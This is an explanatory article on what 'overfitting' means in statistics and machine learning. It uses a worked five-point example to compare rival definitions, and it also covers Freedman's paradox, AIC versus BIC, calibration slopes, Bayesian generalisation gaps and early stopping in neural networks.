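# Overfitting: what the word means in statistics, in machine learning and in everyday use

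## What is overfitting supposed to name, and why do its definitions differ?

Overfitting is a term in statistics and machine learning for a fault in how a model relates to the data used to build it. A model is a rule for predicting an outcome from some inputs, such as the price of a house from its size. People build these rules by adjusting them until they match a set of past cases. If the match is too good, the rule reproduces accidents of those cases, which will not recur, along with whatever holds in general. Statisticians worry about this when they choose variables for a regression, and engineers worry about it when they train neural networks. A very small example shows that the meaning of the word is not obvious, though most people in both groups take it to be.

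### Five points and three curves

Suppose an outcome y follows the rule y = 2x, except that a fair coin flip adds 1 to each observation or subtracts 1 from it. The rule is the signal, and the coin's contribution is the noise. An observer who knows neither records y at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The flips give +1, −1, −1, +1 and −1, so the recorded values are 1, 1, 3, 7 and 7.

The observer tries three models. A flat line has one parameter, a number that the fitting procedure can adjust. A straight line has two, and a fourth-degree polynomial has five, which is enough to pass through all five points. For each model, the observer picks the parameter values that minimize the average squared miss on the five points, called the training error.

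The observer wants a low risk, which is the expected squared miss on a new observation from the same source. Suppose a new observation's x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4, and the coin is tossed again. Anyone who knows the rule and the coin can then calculate the risk exactly.

| Model | Parameters | Training error | Risk | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line, y = 3.8 | 1 | 7.36 | 6.37 | −0.99 |
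| Straight line, y = 0.2 + 1.8x | 2 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 0.21 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 5 | 0 | 1.82 | 1.82 |

The generalisation gap is the risk minus the training error. No model can have a risk below 1 here, because even the true rule is off by 1 every time. Statisticians call this minimum risk the Bayes error.

The polynomial looks perfect on the five points, yet its risk is nearly double the floor, since it reproduces five coin tosses as though they were signal. Beyond the range of the data it is hopeless: at x = 5, where the rule gives 10, it predicts −9. The flat line has the opposite trouble, underfitting. It is too stiff to follow the signal and predicts worst of the three, but its training error gives fair warning of that. (Its gap is negative only because the five recorded inputs are more spread out than new ones usually are.)

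In *Evaluating Statistical Models*, Shalizi (2019) ran a larger experiment of the same kind, fitting polynomials of every degree from 0 to 9 to twenty noisy points around a parabola and testing them on twenty thousand new points. Training error could not rise with the degree, because a cubic, for example, is also a fourth-degree polynomial whose last coefficient is zero. On the new points, the quadratic did best, and the higher-degree polynomials had much larger errors than they had on the training points.

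### Why training error is too low, and what test error can tell

Shalizi writes the training error of any candidate model as its risk plus a random term that depends on the sample. For a model chosen in advance, the random term averages out to zero across samples. But fitting means searching for the candidate with the lowest sum of the two, so a low random term helps a candidate get chosen as much as low risk does. This happens even with a single parameter. In one of Shalizi's illustrations, the true slope of a line is 5, and the slope that best fits twenty noisy points is 4.37. The risk at that slope is about 1.13, compared with a minimum of 1.

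This is why the usual mathematical guarantees about averages don't apply to training error, as Schmidt (2023) explains in *Testing for Overfitting*. They do apply to observations that weren't used in the fitting. The average error on those observations, called the test error, is an unbiased estimate of the risk.

The test error is still only an estimate of the risk. Testing the polynomial above on one new observation at x = 1.5 gives a squared error of 5.7 if the coin adds 1 and 0.15 if it subtracts 1. Someone who saw only the second result might think the polynomial excellent. The uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of test points, and Shalizi could treat the test error as the risk only because twenty thousand points leave so little uncertainty.

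When models are chosen by their test error, the chosen model's error can again be low partly by luck. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound for this effect. Suppose that errors lie between 0 and 1 and that someone compares M prediction rules on n observations. The probability that at least one rule's risk exceeds its measured error by ε or more is at most M × e^(−2nε²). With a thousand observations and an ε of 0.05, the limit is 0.7 per cent for a single rule and 67 per cent for a hundred. For a thousand rules, the bound is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh therefore divide the data into a training set for the parameters, a validation set for choosing between variants, and a test set for the final report.

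None of this is in dispute. The dispute is over which part of it the word "overfitting" refers to.

### A word without an agreed definition

*Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) quotes the Oxford dictionary, which defines overfitting in statistics as producing an analysis that matches one set of data "too closely or exactly" and "may therefore fail" on further data. The definition depends on what counts as "too closely", but the entry gives no measure of closeness.

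Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, doubts that overfitting has any general definition. *Building Trustworthy Machine Learning Models for Astronomy* (2021), by contrast, says the word has a precise definition in machine learning: an overfitted model has learned the noise in its training data along with the trends, and gives larger errors on test data than a properly fitted model would. This describes the polynomial reasonably well, but it combines several conditions, and a model can meet some of them without meeting the others.

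Nico Formánek, of the High Performance Computing Center in Stuttgart, has collected the conditions that people use. Formánek (2025), in *Generalization (or Overfitting)*, lists six ideas of overfitting from the literature of statistics and machine learning:

- the model does not generalise, that is, does not carry over to unseen data;
- the model fits noise;
- the model passes exactly through its training data, or has a training error below the optimum;
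- a complex model generalises worse than a simpler one;
- the model is misspecified, for instance through a weak or wrong prior (the assumptions that a Bayesian analysis starts from);
- the method of inference yields a model that does not generalise.

Formánek then reduces the list to three rival definitions. Under the first, a model is overfitted if it does not generalise; under the second, if it is also too complex; under the third, if its training error is lower than expected. The dictionary does not specify how to measure whether a fit is too close, and each definition can supply a measure. The first uses performance on new data, the second a comparison with a simpler model, and the third the amount of noise that a good model should leave unexplained.

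The polynomial can count as overfitted under all three definitions, which is why textbook authors like examples of its kind. The other two models are harder to classify. The flat line has the highest risk in the table, so if "does not generalise" means "predicts new cases badly", it is absurdly the most overfitted of the three. If the phrase means "does worse on new cases than on old ones", the flat line is not overfitted. But unless this definition allows a small gap, the straight line counts as overfitted, and so does almost any model fitted to data. Statisticians have argued over this consequence in the case of Bayesian methods. In the abstract *What is overfitting?*, Formánek calls the difference between training error and test error (or Bayes error) the most readily agreed concept of overfitting, and leaves it to the modeller to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

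If the definition also refers to complexity, the flat line no longer counts as overfitting, because no simpler model beats it. *Understanding overfitting* (Süzen, 2017) quotes a definition of this kind from Gelman: a complicated model that predicts worse, on average, than a simpler one. The polynomial then overfits, because the straight line predicts better (1.09 against 1.82), and the straight line does not. But this definition requires a way to rank models by complexity. Counting parameters works within a family of polynomials but not in general. Shalizi prefers capacity, the range of different functions that a class of models can approximate. Formánek's abstract, more bluntly, calls simplicity subjective. In an older statistical usage, a model overfits if it has superfluous terms, even if they don't make its predictions worse.

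Defining overfitting as a training error lower than expected leaves open what error to expect. A five-parameter polynomial always passes through five points, so its expected training error is zero. The definition works only if the error is compared with the noise, which here has an average square of 1. Physical scientists can often make this comparison because they know how accurate their instruments are. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) treats residuals, the misses on the fitted data, as a sign of overfitting when they are much smaller than the measurement uncertainties. But it also describes overfitting as poor performance on unseen data, and a reference page of the engineers' association IEEE rules out any diagnosis from training error. In machine learning the noise level is usually unknown, so some data has to be held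 back. When the noise level is known from elsewhere, the training data alone can show that a fit is suspiciously good, but confirming that it is overfitted still requires checking it on new cases.

### Is harm part of the meaning?

The definitions differ more fundamentally in whether they include bad prediction than in which formula they use. An overfitted model predicts badly by definition if bad prediction is part of the meaning, but if overfitting means only a training error below the noise, whether such a model predicts badly is an open question to be settled by experiment or proof.

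Dictionary.com's entry for *overfit* includes the harm in its definition, describing a system that captures noise or quirks of the training set, "thereby reducing its ability to generalize accurately". Curth reads the Oxford entry the same way and concludes that an exact fit to the training data is overfitting only if performance also suffers. The Oxford wording only partly supports this reading, because an analysis that *may* fail on new data may also succeed, and the entry would still seem to count it as overfitted.

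Textbooks don't settle the definition either. Curth quotes *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard text by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, which states that a model with zero training error is overfitted and "will typically generalize poorly". The word "typically" wouldn't belong there if poor generalisation were part of the definition. Curth adds that the book never defines overfitting precisely, and neither does the best-known paper on "benign overfitting", the name for exact fits to noisy data that nevertheless predict well. To readers who consider harm part of the meaning, that name is a contradiction in terms, and Formánek's slides include a warning about it.

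### What exactly is overfitted?

So far, "overfitted" has described a fitted model, a particular curve with particular numbers in it. Formánek also applies the idea to methods: a method overfits if it yields overfitted models. The coin example shows how much the two uses can differ. Suppose all five tosses had come out +1. The recorded points would then lie exactly on the line y = 2x + 1, and fitting a straight line or a fourth-degree polynomial would give the same curve, with a training error of zero and a risk of 2.

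Both observers have the same model, so any judgment of the model must be the same for both, but their methods can be judged differently. Straight-line fitting has a risk of 1.33 averaged over all the ways the five coins can fall, and the polynomial has a risk of 2.07. The first observer used a sensible procedure and had bad luck (all five coins match once in sixteen tries on average), while the second used a procedure that generally does badly. Someone with only one data set and no knowledge of the true rule couldn't tell from the curve which of these had happened.

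Some papers identify overfitting by how a model's error changes during training. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) describes the typical sign as a training error that keeps falling while the validation error stalls or rises. This compares the model with its own earlier state, so no simpler model is needed for comparison.

Overfitting can also describe a whole research process. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examines more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform where many contestants repeatedly score their attempts against the same held-out data. In that study, overfitting means the effect of this reuse on the score. Even if every contestant fit each model carefully, the public ranking could drift away from performance on fresh data, because people keep what scores well. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop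 ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) describes a tool for monitoring such reuse. It notes that overfitting could be defined in various ways and uses a definition that the tool's developers found useful in conversation with programmers, in which the test set overfits by a stated amount ε.

The Oxford entry suits these wider uses because it defines overfitting as the *production* of an analysis, which is something people do. Formánek's slides describe overfitting as a relation between the data, the model and the procedure that selected it. On that view, "this model is overfitted" leaves out the data and the procedure, so two people who agree about the model's errors can still disagree about whether it is overfitted because they have filled in those parts differently.

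## What do statisticians mean by an overfitted model?

When a study records dozens of facts about each person, such as age, weight and income, statisticians must choose which to include in a regression. In this setting, an overfitted model is one with terms that the data do not justify. Douglas Hawkins, in *The Problem of Overfitting* (2004), describes overfitting as a violation of parsimony, which means using more terms or a more complicated method than the problem needs. Hawkins objects to the poor predictions, but also to the need to keep measuring useless variables and the difficulty other people have in applying an elaborate model to their own work. The last two objections would apply even if the predictions were just as good.

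### Superfluous compared with what?

The most obvious definition of an overfitted model is one with more parameters than the true model. If a computer generates data from a rule with ten parameters, a model with twelve has two too many. Burnham and Anderson (2002) reject this definition in their textbook on model selection. They work on biological data, where they think the truth has practically infinitely many parameters, so no fitted model could have more. They instead compare a model with the best approximating model among the candidates, which depends on the sample size. A term that is superfluous with 40 observations can therefore be justified with 4,000.

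To explain what "justified" means, they imagine drawing many samples from the same population. Features that appear in nearly all the samples belong in the model. Features found in only a few belong in the error term, and a modeller who treats them as general has overfitted the data. The coefficients of such a model are often unbiased, but their variance is larger than necessary, and some of the effects are spurious.

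### How noise comes to look significant

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how easily superfluous terms get into a regression. His data were pure noise, in a table of 100 rows and 51 columns, with one column as the outcome and the other fifty as explanatory variables. *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) explains that the danger comes from feeding the results of one procedure into another that uses the same data. Here an analyst selects variables with a first regression, then fits a second one using only those variables.

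Suppose the fifty variables are exactly uncorrelated with one another, and the analyst keeps those with a p-value below 0.25. In the first regression, the noise variables account for about half of the variation in the outcome. With k noise variables and n observations, R² (the share of variation accounted for) averages about k/n, as *Random thoughts on econometric models with (pure) random features* illustrates by simulation. The standard F test, which allows for all fifty variables, is usually not significant.

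Twelve or thirteen variables survive the screen. They have the largest chance correlations with the outcome, so they keep most of the fit, and R² is still about 0.37. The second regression gives an F statistic of about 4, where noise should give about 1, and a p-value below 0.001. Four or five variables are now individually significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with two or three in the first regression. The second calculation does not account for the 37 or so variables the analyst discarded.

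In *Overfitting Explained*, Cohen and Jensen find the same mistake in algorithms that build a model piece by piece. The algorithm picks the best of several candidate pieces, then tests it as though it had been the only candidate. A single useless variable has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test at the 5 per cent level, but the best of twenty independent useless variables has a 64 per cent chance.

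Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, measured how much overfitting distorts a model's conclusions. They simulated 40 observations of an outcome and 20 variables unrelated to it, then ran stepwise selection, which adds and removes variables according to their p-values. With the software's default p-value threshold of 0.15, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the selected coefficients contained the true value, zero, only 41.9 per cent of the time over ten thousand runs. With a threshold of 0.05, none of the intervals would contain zero, because a variable would be selected only if its interval excluded zero.

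They also tried a variable with a real but weak effect of 0.05. When stepwise selection kept it, the estimate averaged 0.168, because the variable was selected only when the sample exaggerated its effect. The variable isn't superfluous, and Lukacs and colleagues distinguish this problem from overfitting in the sense of too many parameters, but the estimate is still badly misleading.

### What each parameter costs

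Training error is too low even when nobody has selected variables, and for least squares the average shortfall has an exact formula. Suppose there are n observations, each the sum of a true mean and independent noise with variance s², and a model with p parameters (counting the intercept) that can represent the true means.

Think of the n outcomes as one point in a space of n dimensions. The p parameters let the fitted values move in p of those dimensions, and least squares puts them as close to the outcomes as it can. Noise has an expected square of s² in every dimension. The fit absorbs the noise in p dimensions and leaves it in the other n − p, so the squared misses add up to (n − p)s² on average. Dividing by n gives

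expected training error = s²(1 − p/n).

Now let the same inputs recur with fresh outcomes. The new noise contributes s² to the average squared miss. The fitted values also still contain the old noise that they absorbed, ps² in total, or ps²/n per observation. The old and new noise are independent, so the two contributions simply add:

expected same-inputs error = s²(1 + p/n).

On average, the error on new data exceeds the training error by 2ps²/n, a difference that statisticians call the optimism of the training error. Half of it arises because fitting the noise in the training data lowers the training error, and half because the fitted noise makes new predictions worse. If the model misses part of the signal, both errors rise by the same squared bias, so the difference doesn't change. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, gives this more general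 result.

In the earlier example of five points around y = 2x, s² is 1. These are the averages over all the ways the coins can fall:

| Model | p | Expected training error | Expected same-inputs error | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 1 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The quadratic has one unnecessary term, which lowers the training error by 0.2 and raises the same-inputs error by 0.2. But the training error of the straight line, which is the correct model, also underestimates its same-inputs error. The polynomial's error of 2 is twice the noise variance, the value Curth derives for every exact fit when the inputs recur.

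Some methods have no parameters to count. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2023), a guide for actuaries, attributes optimism to the covariance between each outcome and its own fitted value, which measures how closely the fit follows changes in that outcome. The optimism is the sum of these covariances multiplied by 2/n. For least squares, the sum is ps², which gives the formula above.

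How much a model overfits depends on the ratio of parameters to observations. Efron fitted a two-parameter model that predicted success from distance to 100 field-goal attempts by a professional football player. It misclassified 31 of the kicks, and Efron estimated that this error rate of 0.31 was too low by only 0.012. When the model was fitted to a random 20 of the kicks, the estimated shortfall was 0.066.

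### Overfitting as an amount

Efron took the expected optimism as a measure of how vulnerable a prediction rule is to overfitting, and suggested that a large value was a reason to retreat to a simpler rule. Eleven years later Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, used the word "overfitting" for the difference itself: estimated prediction error minus training error. (They estimate the error at new inputs, which is also the usual practice in machine learning.) To put the amount on a scale they divide it by the largest value it could reasonably take:

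relative overfitting rate = (prediction error − training error) / (no-information error − training error).

The no-information error is the error rate the rule would have if the inputs were unrelated to the outcomes. An overfitting rate of 0 means no overfitting, and a rate of 1 means the rule's error rate on new cases is as high as the no-information error.

One method they test is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training case. Its training error is always zero in their simulations, since every training case is its own nearest neighbour. With 14 training cases and useful inputs, the rule was wrong on 29 per cent of new cases and the relative rate averaged 0.64. With useless inputs, it was wrong half the time and the relative rate averaged 0.92.

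The rule has no regression terms, so none can be superfluous, yet Efron and Tibshirani call it highly overfitted. The straight line in the coin example is the reverse case, with a gap but no superfluous term. The two definitions also differ in how they depend on sample size. A useless term remains useless at any sample size, but its contribution to the optimism, 2s²/n, approaches zero as n grows.

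### Correcting the score: Cp and AIC

Since training error is too low by 2ps²/n on average, it can be corrected by adding that amount back. Mallows' Cp, a statistic for choosing between regressions, is based on this idea (the usual version is the same sum on another scale). For the five recorded points, the corrected errors are 7.76 for the flat line, 1.68 for the straight line, 1.70 for a cubic and 2 for the fourth-degree polynomial, so the straight line is best by a narrow margin. The correction is right on average, but one small sample can easily differ from the average. In practice s² is also unknown, and analysts usually estimate it from a larger model that they trust to contain the signal.

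Akaike's information criterion, AIC, extends the correction to any model that assigns probabilities to data. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, derive it from the information lost when a model stands in for reality, a quantity named after Kullback and Leibler. The fitting procedure maximises the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed data. Akaike showed that in large samples this maximum overstates the fitted model's expected log-likelihood on fresh data by about K, the number of estimated parameters. Subtracting K and multiplying by −2 gives

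AIC = −2 log(likelihood) + 2K,

and the analyst chooses the model with the lowest value. With normally distributed noise of known variance, the first term is the sum of squared misses divided by s², plus a constant. AIC then ranks regressions exactly as Cp does.

The 2K penalty is an approximation for large samples. Burnham and Anderson recommend a corrected version, AICc, unless there are more than about 40 observations per parameter. AICc adds 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1) to that penalty. The largest model in the Lukacs simulation had 22 parameters (twenty slopes, an intercept and the noise variance) and 40 observations. Its ordinary penalty is 44, and the correction adds almost 60.

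Neither version corrects for searching through many models. Twenty variables make 1,048,576 possible regressions, and the lowest of so many scores is partly luck, as is the lowest of many test errors. Lukacs and colleagues warn that only ranking models by AICc gives results similar to stepwise selection. They fitted all the regressions and averaged the coefficients, counting a coefficient as zero wherever the variable was absent and giving more weight to models with lower AICc. The resulting intervals contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time. For the weak effect of 0.05, the averaged estimate was 0.031, so this method underestimates the effect, though by much less than stepwise selection overestimates it.

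### One useless parameter, two criteria

The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, replaces the penalty 2K with K log n, where log is the natural logarithm. It approximates a Bayesian measure of the evidence for one model over another. Analysts often say that AIC overfits and recommend BIC instead, and they are right if overfitting means including superfluous terms.

Suppose an analyst is considering adding a parameter that is in fact useless. Including it lowers −2 log(likelihood) by a random amount, which in large samples has the distribution of a squared standard normal variable (chi-squared with one degree of freedom). Under AIC the analyst keeps the parameter if the drop exceeds 2, which has a probability of 0.157 however large the sample. With twenty unrelated, useless parameters to consider, an AIC user can expect to keep about three. Under BIC the drop must exceed log n, where n is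 the number of observations. This threshold is 4.6 for a hundred observations, with a probability of 0.032, and 9.2 for ten thousand, with a probability of 0.002.

Burnham and Anderson reply that when people think AIC overfits, it is often because they did not use AICc. This answers only the complaint about small samples. As n grows, AICc converges to AIC, so there is still a 0.157 probability of preferring a model with one unnecessary parameter to the correct smaller model.

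A better defence of AIC starts from how much each mistake adds to prediction error. Estimating a parameter adds s²/n to the same-inputs error, while omitting a real term adds its squared bias. If the squared bias is smaller than s²/n, the model predicts better without the term, even though the effect exists. The table gives the probabilities and added errors for a single term when n is 10,000. The real effect in the second row is small, changing the outcome by 0.03 noise standard deviations for each standard deviation of the input. Added errors are in units of s²/n, and the input is uncorrelated with the others.

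| Term on offer | Kept under AIC | Kept under BIC | Added error, AIC | Added error, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0.157 | 0.002 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Real but small | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1.27 | 5.13 |

Under AIC, the useless term adds about half a unit of loss. This is well above 0.157 because the analyst keeps the term only in samples where it looks large. For the real term, the loss is nearly four units greater under BIC than under AIC, because BIC drops a detectable effect half the time. Ten useless candidate terms for every small real one would be enough to give BIC the advantage. If the real effect were 0.1 instead of 0.03, nearly every analyst would keep it under either criterion.

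Whether AIC or BIC selects the model that predicts better therefore depends on how the real effects are distributed. When a few are large and the rest are exactly zero, BIC does better at both prediction and finding the right terms. If the true model is among a fixed set of candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 1 as the sample grows. AIC does better when many effects taper off gradually, so that some are always barely detectable at the given sample size. Under suitable conditions, if the truth is more complex than every candidate, the model AIC selects has close to the lowest prediction error of any candidate.

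Burnham and Anderson prefer AIC because they believe that most real data have such tapering effects. That belief is plausible for ecology but less so for a study that screens hundreds of arbitrary measurements. They cite the view that underfitting is usually more serious than overfitting, but concede that this does not hold for exploratory studies with 35 to 80 observations and 20 to 80 variables, where they expect substantial overfitting and many spurious effects.

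### Predictions that are too extreme

Medical researchers have another reason to care about overfitting, because doctors act on the predicted numbers. *What you see may not be what you get* (2004), an introduction for psychosomatic researchers, describes overfitting as capitalising on the idiosyncrasies of a sample. The calibration slope is a common way to detect overfitting in clinical prediction, and it doesn't require counting the model's terms.

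Statisticians can check a model that predicts each patient's risk of dying within a month by calculating its calibration slope in new patients. They convert each predicted risk to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and fit a logistic regression of the patients' actual outcomes on the predicted log-odds alone. The calibration slope is the coefficient on the log-odds, and its ideal value is 1. A slope of 0.75 means that the predictions are too spread out, so patients with high predicted risks die less often than predicted and those with low predicted risks die more often.

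Overfitting produces this pattern because absorbed noise spreads out the fitted values. In least squares, let M be the model's improvement over a flat line, which is the drop in the sum of squared misses, divided by s². With q slopes, noise accounts for about q of that improvement even if every variable is useless. Only the remaining share, (M − q)/M, should carry over to new outcomes, so it estimates the calibration slope from the training data. In logistic regression, M is the drop in −2 log(likelihood).

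The remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the predictions towards the average by the same factor. If M is 40 and the model has 10 slopes, the factor is 0.75. If half of all patients die, a predicted risk of 90 per cent becomes 84 per cent, and one of 10 per cent becomes 16 per cent. Shrinkage doesn't change how the patients rank by predicted risk or remove any variables from the model.

The count q has to include the variables that the analyst tried and rejected. For Freedman's example, M is about 36 after screening. Counting only the twelve or thirteen variables kept gives a factor of about 0.65, which wrongly suggests that most of the fit is real. Counting all fifty makes the factor negative, so the analyst should predict the average for everyone, which is correct for pure noise.

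A model can have a slope below 1 without containing superfluous terms. This can happen when a correctly chosen model is fitted to a small sample, or when a sound model is applied at a hospital where the same risk factors matter less. Good calibration also does not guarantee useful predictions. Fissler and colleagues call a model auto-calibrated if, among cases with the same prediction, the average outcome equals that prediction. A model that gives every patient the average risk meets this standard but does not help in deciding whom to treat.

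## What do machine-learning researchers mean by overfitting?

Engineers judge a neural network by its errors, since it has no list of terms to remove. They call it overfitted if its error on new data is well above its training error, if another model would have predicted better, or if the network itself predicted better earlier in training. Real networks often meet only one of these conditions, and recent examples include some language models.

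### A gap between old cases and new ones

The generalisation gap is the easiest of these to measure, because it takes only one model and some held-out data. Yao (2023), in *Bayes is guaranteed to overfit, for any model, any prior*, used it to argue that Bayesian methods always overfit, on every data point. A Bayesian analysis averages the predictions of many candidate parameter values, weighted by their plausibility given the data (these weights form the posterior distribution), instead of picking the best-fitting values. Yao was responding to a popular belief, found in lecture notes the paper quotes, that such a method can't overfit because it never fits any parameters.

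Suppose an observer holds one of two coins without knowing which. One lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After some tosses, the observer assigns a probability of 0.2 to holding the heads-prone coin, so the predicted chance of heads on the next toss is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The coin lands heads. Bayes's rule multiplies each coin's probability by its chance of heads, which gives 0.16 for both. The two coins are now equally likely, so the predicted chance of heads rises to 0.5.

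The model gave the toss a probability of only 0.32 before learning from it and gives it 0.5 afterwards. The usual score for such predictions is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The log loss is 0.69 if the observer scores the toss as a training case and 1.14 if the observer scores it as a new one.

Yao's proof generalises this. The probability of a training case is the ordinary average, over the posterior, of its probabilities under the candidate parameter values. Leaving the case out of the data changes this to a harmonic average, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal: 1/(0.5/0.8 + 0.5/0.2) = 0.32. The harmonic average is lower unless all the numbers are equal. Gelman pointed out that they sometimes are, for instance when the model has no unknown parameters, but these exceptions don't matter much in practice.

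However, the observer with the coin was exactly right to move the prediction from 0.32 to 0.5 after the toss. The gap measures how far the prediction moved. Yao also considers updates that are weaker or stronger than Bayes's rule prescribes. With an update of zero strength, the prior never changes, so the method learns nothing and there is no gap. An infinitely strong update leads to the best-fitting parameter values and the largest gap.

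Gelman's own example has a single observation, y, which is an unknown mean plus noise with a variance of 1. The best-fitting estimate of the mean is y, so the training error is 0, but the expected squared error on a new observation is 2. This gap is the optimism described in the previous section, for one parameter and one observation. Yet an analyst who knows nothing else about the mean has no better guess than y.

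If the mean itself is known to come from a normal distribution around 0 with a variance of 1, the Bayesian estimate is y/2. The average training error then rises to 0.5 and the error on new data falls to 1.5, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1. Averaging predictions over the whole posterior also shrinks the gap. In the original example, without the prior knowledge, the gap in log loss is 1 for the single best estimate and 0.5 for the averaged predictions.

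Other statisticians objected that if a gap is enough, all fitting is overfitting. One asked colleagues not to give the word a technical meaning at odds with ordinary usage, as they had done with "significant". Yao then added a note to the post, distinguishing a positive gap from a complicated model doing worse than a simpler one and limiting the claim to the gap. The note describes the gap as a problem for evaluating models, not for designing them. This seems right, because someone who chooses or weights models by their training scores needs to know the gap. That need led Yao to use the word this way.

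If overfitting is defined as a gap between performance on training cases and on new ones, setting a minimum size for the gap would keep the definition from covering every model. But it would still be little help in choosing a model. A classifier that is right on all its training cases and 80 per cent of new ones has a gap of 20 points, yet it is a better choice than one that is right on 70 per cent of both and has no gap.

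### Which rivals count?

Datacadamia's *Machine Learning*, an online reference page, quotes an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. A learning program produces a classifier that is right on 100 per cent of the training data and 50 per cent of the test data, when it could have produced one that was right on 75 per cent of both. The result is a failure because the program could have done better on the test data. If the labels were coin tosses, the gap between training and test accuracy would be just as large, but every classifier would be right on about half of the new cases, so this one would be no worse than the rest.

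Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) defines overfitting entirely by comparing hypotheses. A hypothesis overfits the training data if the hypothesis space, the set of rules the learner can choose from, contains another hypothesis with a larger error on the training examples but a smaller error over the whole distribution of cases. The definition doesn't require a minimum difference in error or mention complexity. Riddle (1999) repeats it almost word for word in lecture notes on decision trees.

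Its verdict depends heavily on the hypothesis space. Take the straight line that the observer in the five-point example fitted to data from the rule y = 2x, and compare it with two other lines:

| Line | Training error | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| y = 0.2 + 1.8x (fitted) | 0.88 | 1.093 |
| y = 0.5 + 1.75x | 0.925 | 1.083 |
| y = 2x (true rule) | 1 | 1 |

If the hypothesis space contains all straight lines, the fitted line is overfitted, because the true rule does worse on the five points and better on new data. Even the flat line y = 3.8 is overfitted within the space of flat lines, because y = 4 has a higher training error (7.40 against 7.36) and a lower risk (6.33 against 6.37). The hypothesis with the lowest training error hardly ever has exactly the lowest risk, so Mitchell's definition, read literally, counts nearly every fit as overfitted, as does a definition based on the gap.

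The definition becomes selective if a model is compared only with others that the observer actually fitted. Of the three original curves, only the polynomial is then overfitted. This reading suits decision trees well. An algorithm grows a tree one question at a time, so the obvious models to compare with a large tree are the smaller trees it grew from.

Gelman's version of the definition restricts the rivals differently, by requiring them to be simpler. Fissler and colleagues say more precisely that a model overfits, relative to a chosen measure of complexity, if a less complex model has a training error at least as high and a lower risk. Whether a model is overfitted can therefore depend on the measure. All three lines in the table have two adjustable coefficients, so if complexity means the number of coefficients, neither of the other two is simpler than the fitted line, and neither shows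 that it is overfitted. Ridge regression, though, penalises steep slopes. If complexity means steepness, y = 0.5 + 1.75x is simpler than the fitted line and predicts slightly better, so the fitted line is overfitted.

For neural networks, Fissler and colleagues suggest combining the number of weights, the point at which training stops and the strength of any penalty on large weights. They don't say how much each should count relative to the others. For networks large enough to fit their data exactly, they prefer the term "interpolation".

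A definition of this kind must also cover ties, where two models predict equally well. *Understanding overfitting* fits two polynomials to 100 noisy points on a sine curve, one with terms up to x³ and the other with terms up to x⁶. Their typical errors in cross-validation are 0.13 and 0.12, which Süzen treats as equally good. He concludes that the larger polynomial is overfitted by Hawkins's definition, because its extra complexity brings no better fit, but not by Gelman's, which requires worse predictions. However, the larger polynomial has the smaller error, so it is overfitted by Hawkins's definition only if that difference is ignored.

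### Training for too long

Süzen thinks practitioners usually say "overfitting" when they mean overtraining, Süzen's term for a model getting worse as its training continues. A reader of Süzen's post replied that overtraining doesn't exist. Most people who train neural networks watch for this decline, whatever they call it.

Networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small changes to the weights, each of which reduces the error on some of the training data. *Overfitting*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, plots a familiar sign of overfitting, in which test error starts to rise while training error keeps falling. The textbook attributes the rise to growing overconfidence. In one of its examples, a model trained on eight cases gives an outcome a probability of about 2 per cent based on a single relevant case, and further training makes its predictions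 more extreme. In early stopping, engineers track the error on a validation set and keep the network from the step where that error was lowest.

This is Mitchell's comparison, but the only alternatives are the network's own earlier states, so nobody has to argue about which alternatives were available. The point at which test error starts to rise still depends on how the engineer measures error. In some networks test error later falls again, which is a form of double descent.

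### When two losses disagree

Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in three tosses. The best fit to the data is a 100 per cent chance of heads. Poole and Mackworth recommend adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, which gives 80 per cent. Both estimates predict heads on every toss, so they make the same number of mistakes. But when the first tail comes up, the log loss is 1.6 for the 80 per cent estimate and infinite for the 100 per cent estimate.

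Log loss and the error rate can move in opposite directions. A network that classifies cases into two groups might be right 70 per cent of the time and always give its chosen answer a probability of 70 per cent, which makes its average log loss 0.61. After more training, it might be right 73 per cent of the time but always give its chosen answer a probability of 99 per cent, which raises the log loss to 1.25. Early stopping would keep the earlier network if it were based on log loss, but the later one if it were based on the error rate.

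*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a 110-layer network trained to sort small photographs into 100 classes. When the researchers reduced the size of the training steps after 250 passes through the data, both log loss and the error rate dropped at once. Log loss on the test images then rose, while the error rate kept falling, from 29 to 27 per cent. The researchers could correct most of the overconfidence in such networks by dividing the scores behind the probabilities by a single number, tuned on validation data. This adjustment never changes which class comes first. Much of the overfitting measured by log loss can therefore be overconfidence rather than a loss of ability to tell the classes apart, though anyone who needs accurate probabilities still has to correct it.

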